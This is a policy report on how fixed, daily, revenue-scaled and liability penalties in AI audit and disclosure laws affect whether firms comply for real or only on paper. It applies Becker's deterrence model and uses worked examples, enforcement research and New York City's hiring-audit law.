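# How penalty structure shapes compliance with AI audit and disclosure laws

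## What AI audit and disclosure laws require and how they punish breaches

AI audit and disclosure laws require companies to examine their AI systems, or hire an outsider to do it, and then publish or report some of what they know about the risks. New York City enacted Local Law 144, on software that screens job applicants, in 2021. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024, and California, New York State and Illinois have since passed laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act uses the same kind of fine as an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs personal data rather than AI specifically. Authorities have been imposing fines under the GDPR since 2018.

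The penalties in these laws vary widely. A New York employer that skips a required audit risks a $500 penalty on the first day, while a company that supplies a general-purpose model in Europe risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover. A firm can often meet an audit or disclosure duty on paper without learning anything about its system. Whether it does so depends partly on the kind of penalty and who can enforce it, not only on the penalty's size.

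### What the laws ask for

An audit mandate is a legal duty to have an AI system, or a firm's safety practices, examined against stated criteria, usually by an outsider. A simple example is *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), archived by AGORA, which makes it unlawful for an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must at least test for disparate impact (a difference in outcomes between groups, intended or not) across the categories of sex, race and ethnicity that employers already report to the federal government.

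From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's safety duties. A developer is large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, and a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), found no equivalent audit requirement in the California or New York laws.

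A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish information or report it to an authority. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires both. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Whenever it deploys a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Other information goes only to the state. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in Illinois, and both states exempt those reports from their public records laws.

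Many statutes require both an audit and disclosure. The New York City employer must post a summary of the bias audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The Illinois developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A law can also require a firm to assess its own system without bringing in an auditor. Article 55 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate what the Act calls systemic risks.

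### Three ways a firm can respond

An employer that uses software to rank job applications could keep using it with no audit and no notice. It could buy the cheapest audit available, let the vendor choose the data, post the resulting table, and keep using the tool whatever the results. Or it could test the tool on its own applicants, look hardest where the tool is most likely to fail, and give someone the authority to withdraw it.

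In cosmetic compliance, a firm produces the required documents without doing work that could find a serious problem. A real assessment could find such a problem and would change what the firm does if it found one. Real assessment costs more, mostly because a firm that finds a problem may have to delay a product or give up a tool it likes.

The two are hard to tell apart from outside because they can produce the same document. A report that records no serious problem can come from a rigorous test of a sound system or a weak test of a poor one. Whether an assessment is real also depends partly on what the firm would have done with a bad result, which nobody can observe when the result is good.

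The way a law is drafted can make this worse. Local Law 144 sets no passing mark, so an employer can satisfy the audit duty even if the audit summary it publishes is alarming, though ordinary discrimination law still applies. The public can use the city's complaint page, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, to report employers that did not have the audit done, did not post the summary or did not give the notices. These complaints all concern missing documents, and the page has no option for a job applicant who suspects that the audit was worthless.

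Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An applicant who sees no audit on an employer's website usually cannot know whether the employer's software meets that description, and so cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

Outsiders see even less of what frontier developers do. California requires only summaries of their risk assessments and lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer can also be penalized for breaking its own safety framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Proving either breach will probably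 require evidence from inside the company, which is one reason the statute also protects employees who report dangers or violations.

Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports the Illinois audit duty, said in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* that the bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". That fairly describes the auditor's position, since the developer must show the auditor unredacted material. The public gets the redacted report, so it has to trust the auditor instead of the developer.

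### Four forms of penalty

A fixed penalty is a set or capped sum per violation that does not depend on the firm's size. California's cap of $1 million per violation is the same for a developer with $600 million in revenue as for one with $60 billion.

A daily-accruing penalty grows for each day, or other set period, that a breach continues. Under New York State's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, a state office may charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a required statement about its ownership and contacts (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

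A revenue-scaled penalty is a fine capped at a percentage of the firm's turnover. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of its basic principles (*CHAPTER VIII*, the articles on remedies and penalties, as reproduced by CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority).

Liability is a duty to pay for harm caused, which those harmed or the state can enforce in court. Under the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage because a company infringed the regulation can claim compensation from the company.

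The GDPR caps upper-tier fines at €20 million or 4% of a company's turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and below that the cap is fixed at €20 million. A company with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a cap of 20% of its turnover, five times the percentage for companies above €500 million. In the GDPR's lower tier (€10 million or 2%), the two amounts are also equal at €500 million. The same is true of most of the AI Act's tiers, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out in a chart: €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those on general-purpose models. The exception is the tier for giving authorities misleading information (€7.5 million or 1%), where the amounts are equal at €750 million.

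Liability differs from the other penalties because a compensation claim requires somebody who has suffered harm and can trace it to the firm, while a fine requires only a breach. A misleading safety report may not hurt anyone for years, if it ever does.

| Law | Fixed | Daily-accruing | Revenue-scaled | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Up to $500, then $500 to $1,500 | Each day of use is a new violation | None | None created; existing rights to sue remain |
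| GDPR | €10m or €20m, as alternative caps | None in the regulation itself | Up to 2% or 4% of turnover | Compensation for damage |
| EU AI Act | €7.5m, €15m or €35m, as alternative caps | Periodic penalty payments | Up to 1%, 3% or 7% of turnover | None created |
| California SB 53 | Up to $1m | None | None | None created |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1m, then up to $3m | $1,000 a day for an unfiled or uncorrected statement | None | None created |
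| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Up to $1m, then up to $3m | $1,000 a day for an unfiled or uncorrected statement | None | None created |

### The ceiling, the fine and the money

Each figure in a table like this is the maximum that the statute allows. The fine that an authority or court imposes is a separate amount, and so is the sum that the state finally collects. Reports of "a 4% fine" often do not distinguish between the three.

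A hypothetical company with a turnover of €10 billion faces an upper GDPR fine ceiling of €400 million. The data protection authority finds a breach and fines it €60 million. On appeal, a court cuts the fine to €40 million, which the company pays three years after the breach. A firm deciding how much to spend on assessment should consider the €40 million, the delay, and the chance that the authority never opens a case.

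The laws deliberately allow fines below the maximum. Article 83 of the GDPR directs authorities to weigh, among other things, the gravity and duration of the infringement, whether the company acted intentionally, what it did to limit the damage, how far it cooperated, whether it reported the breach itself, and what it gained financially. If one set of linked operations breaks several provisions, the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the most serious violation. The three state frontier laws require only that the amount depend on the severity of the violation. Fewer laws set a minimum fine. Local Law 144 sets one of $500 for violations after the first day, while the state frontier laws leave courts free to impose a token sum.

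Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must give a model provider its preliminary findings and a hearing before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

When a law sets penalties per violation, the maximum total can be hard to determine because it depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Local Law 144 is fairly clear that each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, as is each failure to notify a candidate. An employer that fails to notify 100 candidates on the first day therefore faces up to $50,000, and up to $150,000 for another 100 the next day. California's statute has no such counting rule. A court would have to decide whether a safety framework that stays defective for six months is one violation or many, and the answer could change the maximum by a factor of a hundred or more.

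### Who can enforce

Some regulators can impose a fine themselves, and a company that objects must then go to court. The European Commission has this power over providers of general-purpose models, and data protection authorities have it under the GDPR in most member states. An American attorney general has to sue and win, and all three state frontier laws require this for their million-dollar penalties. The exception is the $1,000 daily charge in New York and Illinois, which a state agency can impose after notice and a hearing.

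A private right of action lets individuals, and not only an authority, sue over a breach of a statute. The GDPR gives this right to people whose data a company has mishandled, and lets them appoint a non-profit body to act for them. New York and Illinois rule it out (for New York's wording, see the New York State Senate's *Violations*, 2026). In California, only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalty, but an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue the developer directly.

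The choice of enforcer matters as much as the size of the fine, because deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, and the enforcer largely determines that chance. The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Larger fines would have done little to fix either problem.

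Legislators can guard against a passive enforcer in a few ways. Under the GDPR, a person whose complaint goes unanswered for three months can take the authority itself to court. The California and Illinois frontier laws give the public no similar right. New York and Illinois bill large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so the agencies need not depend entirely on funding from the legislature. Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 expanded the powers of the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

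### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone writing or evaluating a penalty clause for one of these laws faces a series of questions, and the later ones are hard to answer before the earlier ones.

1. Does the penalty, allowing for the chance that the firm never pays it, exceed what the firm saves by not complying?
2. Is a small fixed sum ever enough to make firms act?
3. Should the sum keep growing until the firm complies, and for which breaches does that work?
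4. Should the ceiling rise with revenue, and do authorities impose fines anywhere near such ceilings?
5. Should the firm also pay for the harm it causes, and could it afford to?
6. How should the law treat a firm that finds a problem and reports it, so that the penalty does not teach firms to stop looking?
7. Who checks that the audit could have found anything?
8. How do the penalties in the present frontier laws measure up, and which stronger sanctions would suit developers of that size?

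## Working out whether a penalty outweighs the saving from non-compliance

Economists usually approach the first of these questions with Gary Becker's 1968 model of deterrence. The model, set out in an essay reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. Becker wrote mainly about crimes such as burglary and tax evasion, but other economists have since applied the model to factories that pollute, and it fits a firm that owes an audit just as well.

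The model has two main quantities: the probability that the state convicts an offender, and the size of the punishment. Raising either one reduces offences. For an offender who neither likes nor dislikes risk, only the product of the two, the expected penalty, matters. A one-in-ten chance of a $100,000 fine therefore deters such an offender as much as a certain fine of $10,000.

This means the cheapest policy in theory is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormously, because inspectors and courts cost money, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker thought the pressure to save on policing might explain why English-speaking countries punished so harshly and convicted so rarely in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He also hinted that the policy could fail because judges and juries may be unwilling to convict.

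### Three options instead of two

A firm with an audit or disclosure duty can obey the law, break it, or comply only cosmetically. Becker's model includes only the first two options, and adding the third changes the calculation a good deal.

Suppose a real assessment costs the firm R, including any loss it expects from acting on a bad result, and cosmetic work costs C. The fine, F, is the sum the firm would actually pay, not the statutory ceiling. The authority punishes a firm that does nothing with probability q, and a firm that does cosmetic work with probability s. Normally s is much lower than q, because a missing report is easier to spot than a weak test.

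The expected cost of each option is:

- doing nothing: qF
- cosmetic work: C + sF
- real assessment: R

The last line assumes that the authority never punishes a firm whose assessment is real. A firm that simply minimises its expected cost will choose real assessment if R is lower than both of the other figures. For real assessment to be cheaper than doing nothing, R must be less than qF, so:

F > R/q

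For it to be cheaper than cosmetic work, R must be less than C + sF. Subtracting C from both sides and dividing by s gives:

F > (R − C)/s

The fine has to meet both conditions. The second is harder to meet whenever s/q is less than 1 − C/R. Paperwork usually costs a small fraction of what real assessment costs, so 1 − C/R is close to 1, and the second condition is harder to meet unless the authority catches cosmetic work almost as often as it catches missing documents.

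The second condition does not contain q. If an authority doubled the number of inspectors who check whether firms have posted their reports, more firms would post them, but a firm that already does cosmetic work would have no new reason to do better.

### A worked example

This example uses an invented AI developer with revenue of $600 million, enough to make it a large frontier developer under the Illinois law. A real assessment would cost $4 million and cosmetic work $0.2 million. The chance of punishment is 0.6 if the developer does nothing and 0.05 if it does cosmetic work. The table gives the expected cost of each option at four sizes of fine, with an extra column for an authority that catches cosmetic work half the time.

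| Fine | Do nothing | Cosmetic work, s = 0.05 | Cosmetic work, s = 0.5 | Real assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2m | $0.12m | $0.21m | $0.3m | $4m |
| $1m | $0.6m | $0.25m | $0.7m | $4m |
| $10m | $6m | $0.7m | $5.2m | $4m |
| $80m | $48m | $4.2m | $40.2m | $4m |

With a fine of $1 million, California's cap for a single violation, cosmetic work is the cheapest option at $0.25 million. Multiplying the fine by ten raises the cost of doing nothing to $6 million, more than the cost of real assessment. Every firm like this one would then file its documents, so the law would appear to be working, but cosmetic work would still cost only $0.7 million.

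The first condition requires a fine above $6.7 million, and the second requires one above $76 million, nearly 13% of the company's revenue. Cosmetic work becomes cheaper than doing nothing once the fine passes C/(q − s), or about $0.36 million. Any fine between $0.36 million and $76 million therefore leads the company to do cosmetic work. Within that range, a legislature could raise the fine a hundredfold and collect more revenue without changing the company's behaviour.

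If the authority caught cosmetic work half the time, the threshold would fall from $76 million to $7.6 million, and a $10 million fine would be enough. Better detection would not make a small fine sufficient, though. With a $1 million fine, it makes doing nothing the cheapest choice, because the paperwork no longer gives the company much protection. Even if the authority caught cosmetic work every time, that work would cost the company $1.2 million, compared with $4 million for real compliance. Whatever the chance of detection, the fine must exceed R − C, which is $3.8 million here.

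The result is also very sensitive to R, which outsiders can hardly estimate. If a real assessment might delay the company's main product, R could easily be $40 million, and the fine would have to exceed $796 million. That is more than the company's annual revenue, and raising a fine beyond what a firm can pay adds no deterrence.

### What the model leaves out

Firms sometimes want to know what is wrong with their products. If the information from a real assessment is worth $1 million to the developer, the assessment's net cost falls from $4 million to $3 million and the necessary fine falls from $76 million to $56 million. If the information is worth more than the assessment costs, the firm has reason to do the assessment even without a fine. But the information can also hurt the firm, because a real assessment may uncover a breach that the firm then has to report. Unless the law reduces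 fines for self-reporting, that risk is part of R.

Damage to a firm's reputation can add to the penalty. Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), described studies that linked poor environmental performance to lower company valuations, and others that linked lower emissions to pressure from neighbours. If the invented developer would lose $30 million in business from being exposed, a fine of $46 million would have the same effect as the original $76 million. The firm would lose that business only if somebody exposed it, so it discounts the loss by the same low s as the fine.

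An authority can often fine a firm and also order it to do the missing work. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), EPA enforcement in fiscal year 2011 forced companies to pay $168 million in fines and invest about $19 billion in pollution control. Such an order adds R to the cost of getting caught. With s at 0.05, the order lowers the developer's threshold only from $76 million to $72 million.

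Not all managers weigh penalties against savings, and some do not know the rules. Shimshack cited a survey of Danish livestock farmers in which those who were well aware of the rules had compliance levels 28% higher than those who were not. Farmers who care about complying may also take more trouble to learn the rules, but Shimshack thought later work supported the view that knowing the rules improves compliance, because American facilities subject to more complex hazardous-waste rules broke them more often. Managers' attitudes also mattered in a study of 13 pulp and paper mills in four countries, where firms whose managers took a proactive approach invested in better equipment and more day-to-day oversight.

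Authorities also make mistakes. If there is a probability w that the authority punishes a firm whose assessment was real, real assessment costs R + wF, and the second condition becomes:

F > (R − C)/(s − w)

In the example, a 2% chance of wrongful punishment raises the necessary fine from $76 million to about $127 million. If w is as high as s, no fine is large enough, because doing the work properly doesn't reduce the firm's chance of being fined. Becker added in a later lecture that the state should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people. Wrongful punishment could be a serious problem for AI laws, since experts still disagree about what makes a safety assessment adequate, and an inspector could easily mistake an unusual assessment for a bad one.

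### Whether fines change what companies do

The best evidence that penalties affect companies comes from American pollution law. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, reviewed the research, most of it on the EPA and state agencies. They found that inspections and penalties consistently reduced later violations, both at the firms regulators targeted and at other firms, and also lowered emissions. According to The Regulatory Review, some plants already within their limits cut their emissions further.

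Fining one firm can greatly improve compliance at others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in 23 jurisdictions, using monthly discharge records from 1988 to 1996. Regulators recorded 423 violations and imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. Yet one additional fine cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds the following year. Nearly all of this reduction came from mills revising their opinion of the regulator, and the mill that paid the fine improved only slightly more than its neighbours. The reputational effect shrank to about 27% in the second year.

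The existence of a fine mattered much more than its size. A 1% increase in the amount reduced statewide violations by 0.11%, so doubling a fine would have cut them by less than a tenth. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but much less than an extra fine did. In terms of the model, the fines seem to have mainly raised the mills' estimate of the probability of punishment, because the mills knew that fines were possible but had doubted that anyone would impose them.

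Shimshack and Ward also addressed a problem that affects most research of this kind. Regulators concentrate on firms that are already complying poorly, so a simple comparison can make enforcement look useless or harmful. In their data, a plain regression associated formal warnings with more violations at the mills that received them. That association disappeared once they controlled for lasting differences between mills and for how regulators chose which mills to inspect.

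These results apply only partly to audits. A mill must keep a measurable discharge below a set number and report that measurement every month. To comply cosmetically, it would have to falsify its readings, for which employees can go to prison. Shimshack and Ward tested whether mills reported different compliance when an inspector was present, and found no sign of cheating. They also excluded fines for paperwork and reporting errors. The study is therefore good evidence that fines deter breaches a regulator can readily see. An AI safety assessment has no equivalent of a discharge meter, so the study offers little evidence about s, the chance of catching a document that is complete but worthless.

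Regulators actually imposed all of those fines. *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (Stafford, 2002) instead compared the number of violations before and after an EPA rule change raised the maximum penalty for hazardous-waste offences, and found that violations fell. The study had no data on the penalties regulators then imposed, so firms may have responded to the higher maximum alone or to tougher enforcement that came with it. The comparison may also attribute to the new rule a decline that was already under way for other reasons.

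Research on corporate crime in general is less encouraging. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), systematically reviewed 106 studies of laws, inspections, punishments and gentler measures. When they combined ten studies that compared companies at one point in time, they found that punitive sanctions had no significant effect on corporate offending, according to CrimeSolutions' summary on a US Department of Justice website. A 2016 follow-up, *What Works?*, drew on 58 studies and found that regulatory policy could deter companies, though not consistently. It also noted that researchers do not define "corporate crime" clearly or in the same way.

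The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. Companies with the most penalties tend to be the worst offenders, a problem that Shimshack and Ward corrected for and that especially affects cross-sectional studies. Corporate crime also covers many kinds of conduct, much of it hidden, while the pollution studies cover offences that firms must report themselves. An inadequate safety assessment is probably closer to the hidden kind, so the pollution results may overstate how well penalties would deter it, and the null result is weak evidence that they would not. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out plans for an updated review.

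### Raising the penalty for repeat offenders

A regulator can keep ordinary fines low and threaten much harsher treatment for firms that offend again. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA does this by designating repeat offenders "high priority violators", which brings closer scrutiny. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the value of this policy in *Escalation of Scrutiny*. Their sample covered 107,705 plants, according to a summary by Figueiredo. They modelled plants as deciding when to invest in cleaner equipment, knowing how the regulator would treat them later, and estimated how costly investment, fines and high-priority status were to different plants.

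They then used the model to simulate a regulator that did not escalate. With total fines held constant, the damage from pollution rose by 164%. Holding the damage constant instead required raising fines by 519%. Escalation gives a plant that has offended once a strong reason to invest before it offends again, and most plants never pay the heavy fine. The EPA did not actually abandon escalation, so these figures depend on how well the model captures plants' decisions. They do strengthen the case for tougher treatment of repeat offenders. In 2007 Shimshack had listed this among the ideas that the research suggested but had not conclusively shown, and had warned of important exceptions.

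Escalation could also help with the invented developer. Suppose a first finding of cosmetic work brings a $1 million fine and closer supervision, after which the authority has a 50% chance of catching cosmetic work and fines it $10 million. Cosmetic work would then have an expected cost of $5.2 million each time, making real assessment cheaper at $4 million. But if the company files once a year and the authority initially catches cosmetic work 5% of the time, the first finding would take 20 years on average.

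### When a fine works like a price

Becker's model implies that any fine, however small, should reduce the behaviour it punishes. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998; a draft of the paper published in 2000), a field study of Israeli day-care centres, is the best-known challenge to this. The researchers counted the parents who came late to collect their children over four weeks. Some of the centres then charged late parents a small fine of 10 shekels per child for the next twelve weeks. The number of late parents at those centres rose, and it did not come back down when the fine was removed.

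Gneezy and Rustichini argued that the fine had turned a favour into a purchase. Late parents who had been imposing on a teacher who had to stay behind were now buying extra child care at a low price. Something similar could happen inside a company. If the invented developer's managers valued doing the job properly at $4 million, they would choose real assessment without any fine. But if a $1 million fine led them to see the duty as one more business cost, and they then valued doing the job properly at only $1 million, real assessment would cost $3 million, against $0.25 million for cosmetic work.

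The scope of the finding is disputed. A reader commenting on a statistics blog post, *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), pointed out that lateness varied widely between centres and that four weeks is a short time in which to establish what was normal for each. The original data also included only a weekly average for each centre. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the design to collect more detail. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, re-examined the finding with online survey experiments. These give researchers more control than a field study, but people may not behave at a day-care centre as they say they would in a survey.

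Parents collecting their children are very different from a company with a legal department. The fine was also very small, so the study cannot show what a large one would have done, but it does give a reason to distrust token fines in particular. Some research on companies, which compares how often regulators punish with how severely, suggests the same.

### Certainty or severity

In Becker's model, "certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment" only for offenders who enjoy risk. Becker quoted this remark, which he credited to Lord Shawness, and many people with experience of the courts agree with it. In the model, a 10% increase in the fine deters someone who dislikes risk more than a 10% increase in the chance of paying it, while the two increases are equally effective on someone indifferent to risk. The theory doesn't establish which of these attitudes to risk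 an AI company has.

Experiments and field data differ on whether the probability or the severity of punishment deters people more. Statistics on ordinary crime mostly show that probability matters more. In a laboratory experiment, Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, found that an increase in severity deterred people more than an equivalent increase in probability. Friesen and Earnhart (2012), in *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment*, gave hypothetical choices to people responsible for environmental compliance and found them equally sensitive to both.

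Earnhart and Friesen (2014) made the closest comparison in a real regulatory system in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, which studied wastewater from large American chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. They measured certainty by how often the federal authorities imposed penalties, and severity by the average size of those penalties. When both were high, raising either one reduced pollution, and raising certainty reduced it more, but when both were low, raising either could increase pollution. More frequent penalties against other plants were associated with higher discharges in 70% of the monthly observations and with lower ones in only 10%. They suggested that managers who saw a neighbour punished might conclude that "the storm has passed", or that small penalties might create ill will.

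This fits the day-care result but is not strong support for it. Only one of Earnhart and Friesen's three measures of enforcement produced significant effects, although it was the one they had expected to work best. The average plant discharged less than a third of what its permit allowed, so much of the variation was among plants well within the law. The explanations about ill will and storms are guesses about motives that discharge records cannot confirm. In the published version, *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2023), Earnhart and Friesen again found both kinds of deterrence when certainty and severity were high.

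Their finding that each kind of deterrence works better when the other is strong also follows from multiplication. Raising s by one percentage point adds $10,000 to the expected cost of cosmetic work if the fine is $1 million, but $760,000 if the fine is $76 million. Raising the fine by $1 million adds $50,000 when s is 0.05 and $500,000 when s is 0.5. When a law has a small fine and little scrutiny, a modest increase in only one of them adds almost no deterrence.

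Where fines are already substantial, there are practical reasons to raise the chance of a penalty before raising its size. An authority that catches 5% of cosmetic assessments has plenty of room to improve, whereas a fine ten times larger may be more than the courts will impose or the firm can pay. Other firms also learn what to expect from each penalty, as the paper mills did. Inspections alone may have less effect on large companies. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that in the 1980s paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections than other mills did, and more to other enforcement actions.

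In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a survey covering pollution, workplace safety and tax, Alm and Shimshack conclude that traditional enforcement has an important effect but that deterrence does not explain everything companies do. None of these studies measured how often authorities catch an audit that was not designed to find anything, and apart from some experiments on auditors, there is little evidence on this question.

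Someone drafting a penalty clause can still use the second condition without knowing s, by turning it round to find the chance of detection that a given fine would need:

s > (R − C)/F

For the invented developer, a $10 million fine would outweigh the saving only if the authority caught more than 38% of cosmetic assessments. A fine of 3% of revenue, or $18 million, would do so at a detection rate just over 21%. The drafter can then ask the people who would enforce the law whether they could catch that share with the staff, expertise and access to internal records the law gives them.

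## Small fixed fines: what happened under New York City's hiring audit law

New York City assigned enforcement of Local Law 144 to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which is better known for pursuing hidden fees and unpaid wages. After almost two years of enforcement, its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The administration in office when the law passed had given the agency no new resources to build that expertise.

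The law requires AI audits and backs that requirement with a small fine. DCWP has enforced it since July 2023, so there is a longer record of how firms behave under it than under the frontier AI laws.

### What employers have to do

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies, and covers both hiring and promotions. It requires the yearly bias audit and the posted summary, and it gives some rights to candidates who live in the city.

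The employer must tell these candidates in advance that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law requires it to agree. If the employer's website does not explain what data the tool collects, a candidate can ask in writing, and the employer has 30 days to answer.

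The statute set a start date of 1 January 2023. DCWP went through two rounds of rule-making, postponed the start twice, and began enforcement on 5 July 2023.

The employer bears all these duties, although most employers rent their software from a vendor that trains and maintains it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city can regulate employers in its own jurisdiction but not software companies based elsewhere.

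### How large the fine can get

Since each day of unlawful use is a separate violation costing up to $1,500, Wright and colleagues give a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 × 365. The true figure is $1,000 lower, because the first day's violation cannot cost more than $500:

$500 + (364 × $1,500) = $546,500

The city's own penalty schedule suggests that a first-time offender would pay much less. The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York sets the penalty at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for any after that. A violation normally counts as a second or third only if the employer has already pleaded guilty to, lost or settled a case under the same provision within two years. On that reading, each day in an employer's first case costs $375, or $136,875 for a full year. An employer that loses by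 default because it ignored the case pays $500 a day, or $182,500 for a full year. The schedule seems to conflict with the statute, which sets a minimum of $500 for violations after the first day, and a tribunal might well follow the statute.

The total also depends on what counts as one violation. Wright and colleagues consider it unclear whether the city should count by system, applicant or job posting. The statute is clearer about missing audits, since it counts days of use. For notices, it makes the failure to provide "any notice to a candidate or an employee" a separate violation. The HR Policy Association, an employers' group, took this to mean one violation each time an employer fails to notify someone. The law firm Fisher Phillips stressed instead that the statute contains three notice duties that an employer can breach separately, and that it puts no cap on the total.

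The two readings can be combined. The table below applies them to a hypothetical employer that runs an unaudited tool every day for a year on 10,000 city residents and notifies none of them. It counts at most two notices per person, because the employer owes the third only on request.

| What counts as a violation | Number in the year | At $375 each | At the statutory maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each day of use without an audit | 365 | $136,875 | $546,500 |
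| Each candidate not notified | 10,000 | $3.75m | About $15m |
| Each missing notice, two per candidate | 20,000 | $7.5m | About $30m |

The counting rule changes the maximum penalty by a factor of about 55, while the choice between $375 and $1,500 per violation changes it by a factor of four. A large employer that ignored the notice duty could therefore owe a large sum, but an employer of any size that sent every notice and never had the audit done would owe at most about half a million dollars a year.

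An employer that uses an unaudited tool, even for 200 days, pays nothing unless DCWP learns about the tool, decides that the law covers it, and wins a case. The penalty then also covers the earlier days that the city can prove. But if the chance of such a case is one in a thousand, the expected penalty for a full year without an audit is at most about $547, so charging by the day gives the employer little reason to get an audit sooner.

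### What 155 students found

In the fullest study of compliance, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students from a Cornell University lecture course to search employers' websites as a job-seeker might. After an hour of training, each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The searches ran from 24 October to 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

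Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 of the 391 had posted both.

The count has errors in both directions. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The sample came mostly from firms that had hired Cornell graduates, and employers that recruit large numbers of hourly workers may use these tools more, or differently. But the researchers also deliberately added the 14 employers whose audit reports they had found in an earlier pilot search. About three-quarters of the eligible pool went into the final sample, so perhaps ten or eleven of the 18 reports came from firms already known to have posted one. The rate among ordinary employers was probably well below the reported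 5%.

Even published documents were hard to find. Students often gave up, after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit report. Employers put them in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Journalists had the same trouble. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that tips from lawyers and auditors, and the *Cybersecurity Law Report*'s own searches, had turned up only five companies' results in the weeks after the law took effect.

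Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied an audit report, and one said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs in order to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that some employers had avoided the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

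These withdrawals are the clearest sign that the law changed anyone's behaviour, and no fine was needed to produce them. It is harder to say whether they were a success. The law's supporters presumably wanted firms to give up biased tools, but a firm can give up a tool without testing it, and the human recruiters who replace it may be more or less biased.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues decline to conclude from these figures that 95% of employers were breaking the law. They coined the term "null compliance" for a state in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit or notice is a breach, because they cannot tell whether the law applies. The term describes what the public knows, not a third legal status between obeying the law and breaking it.

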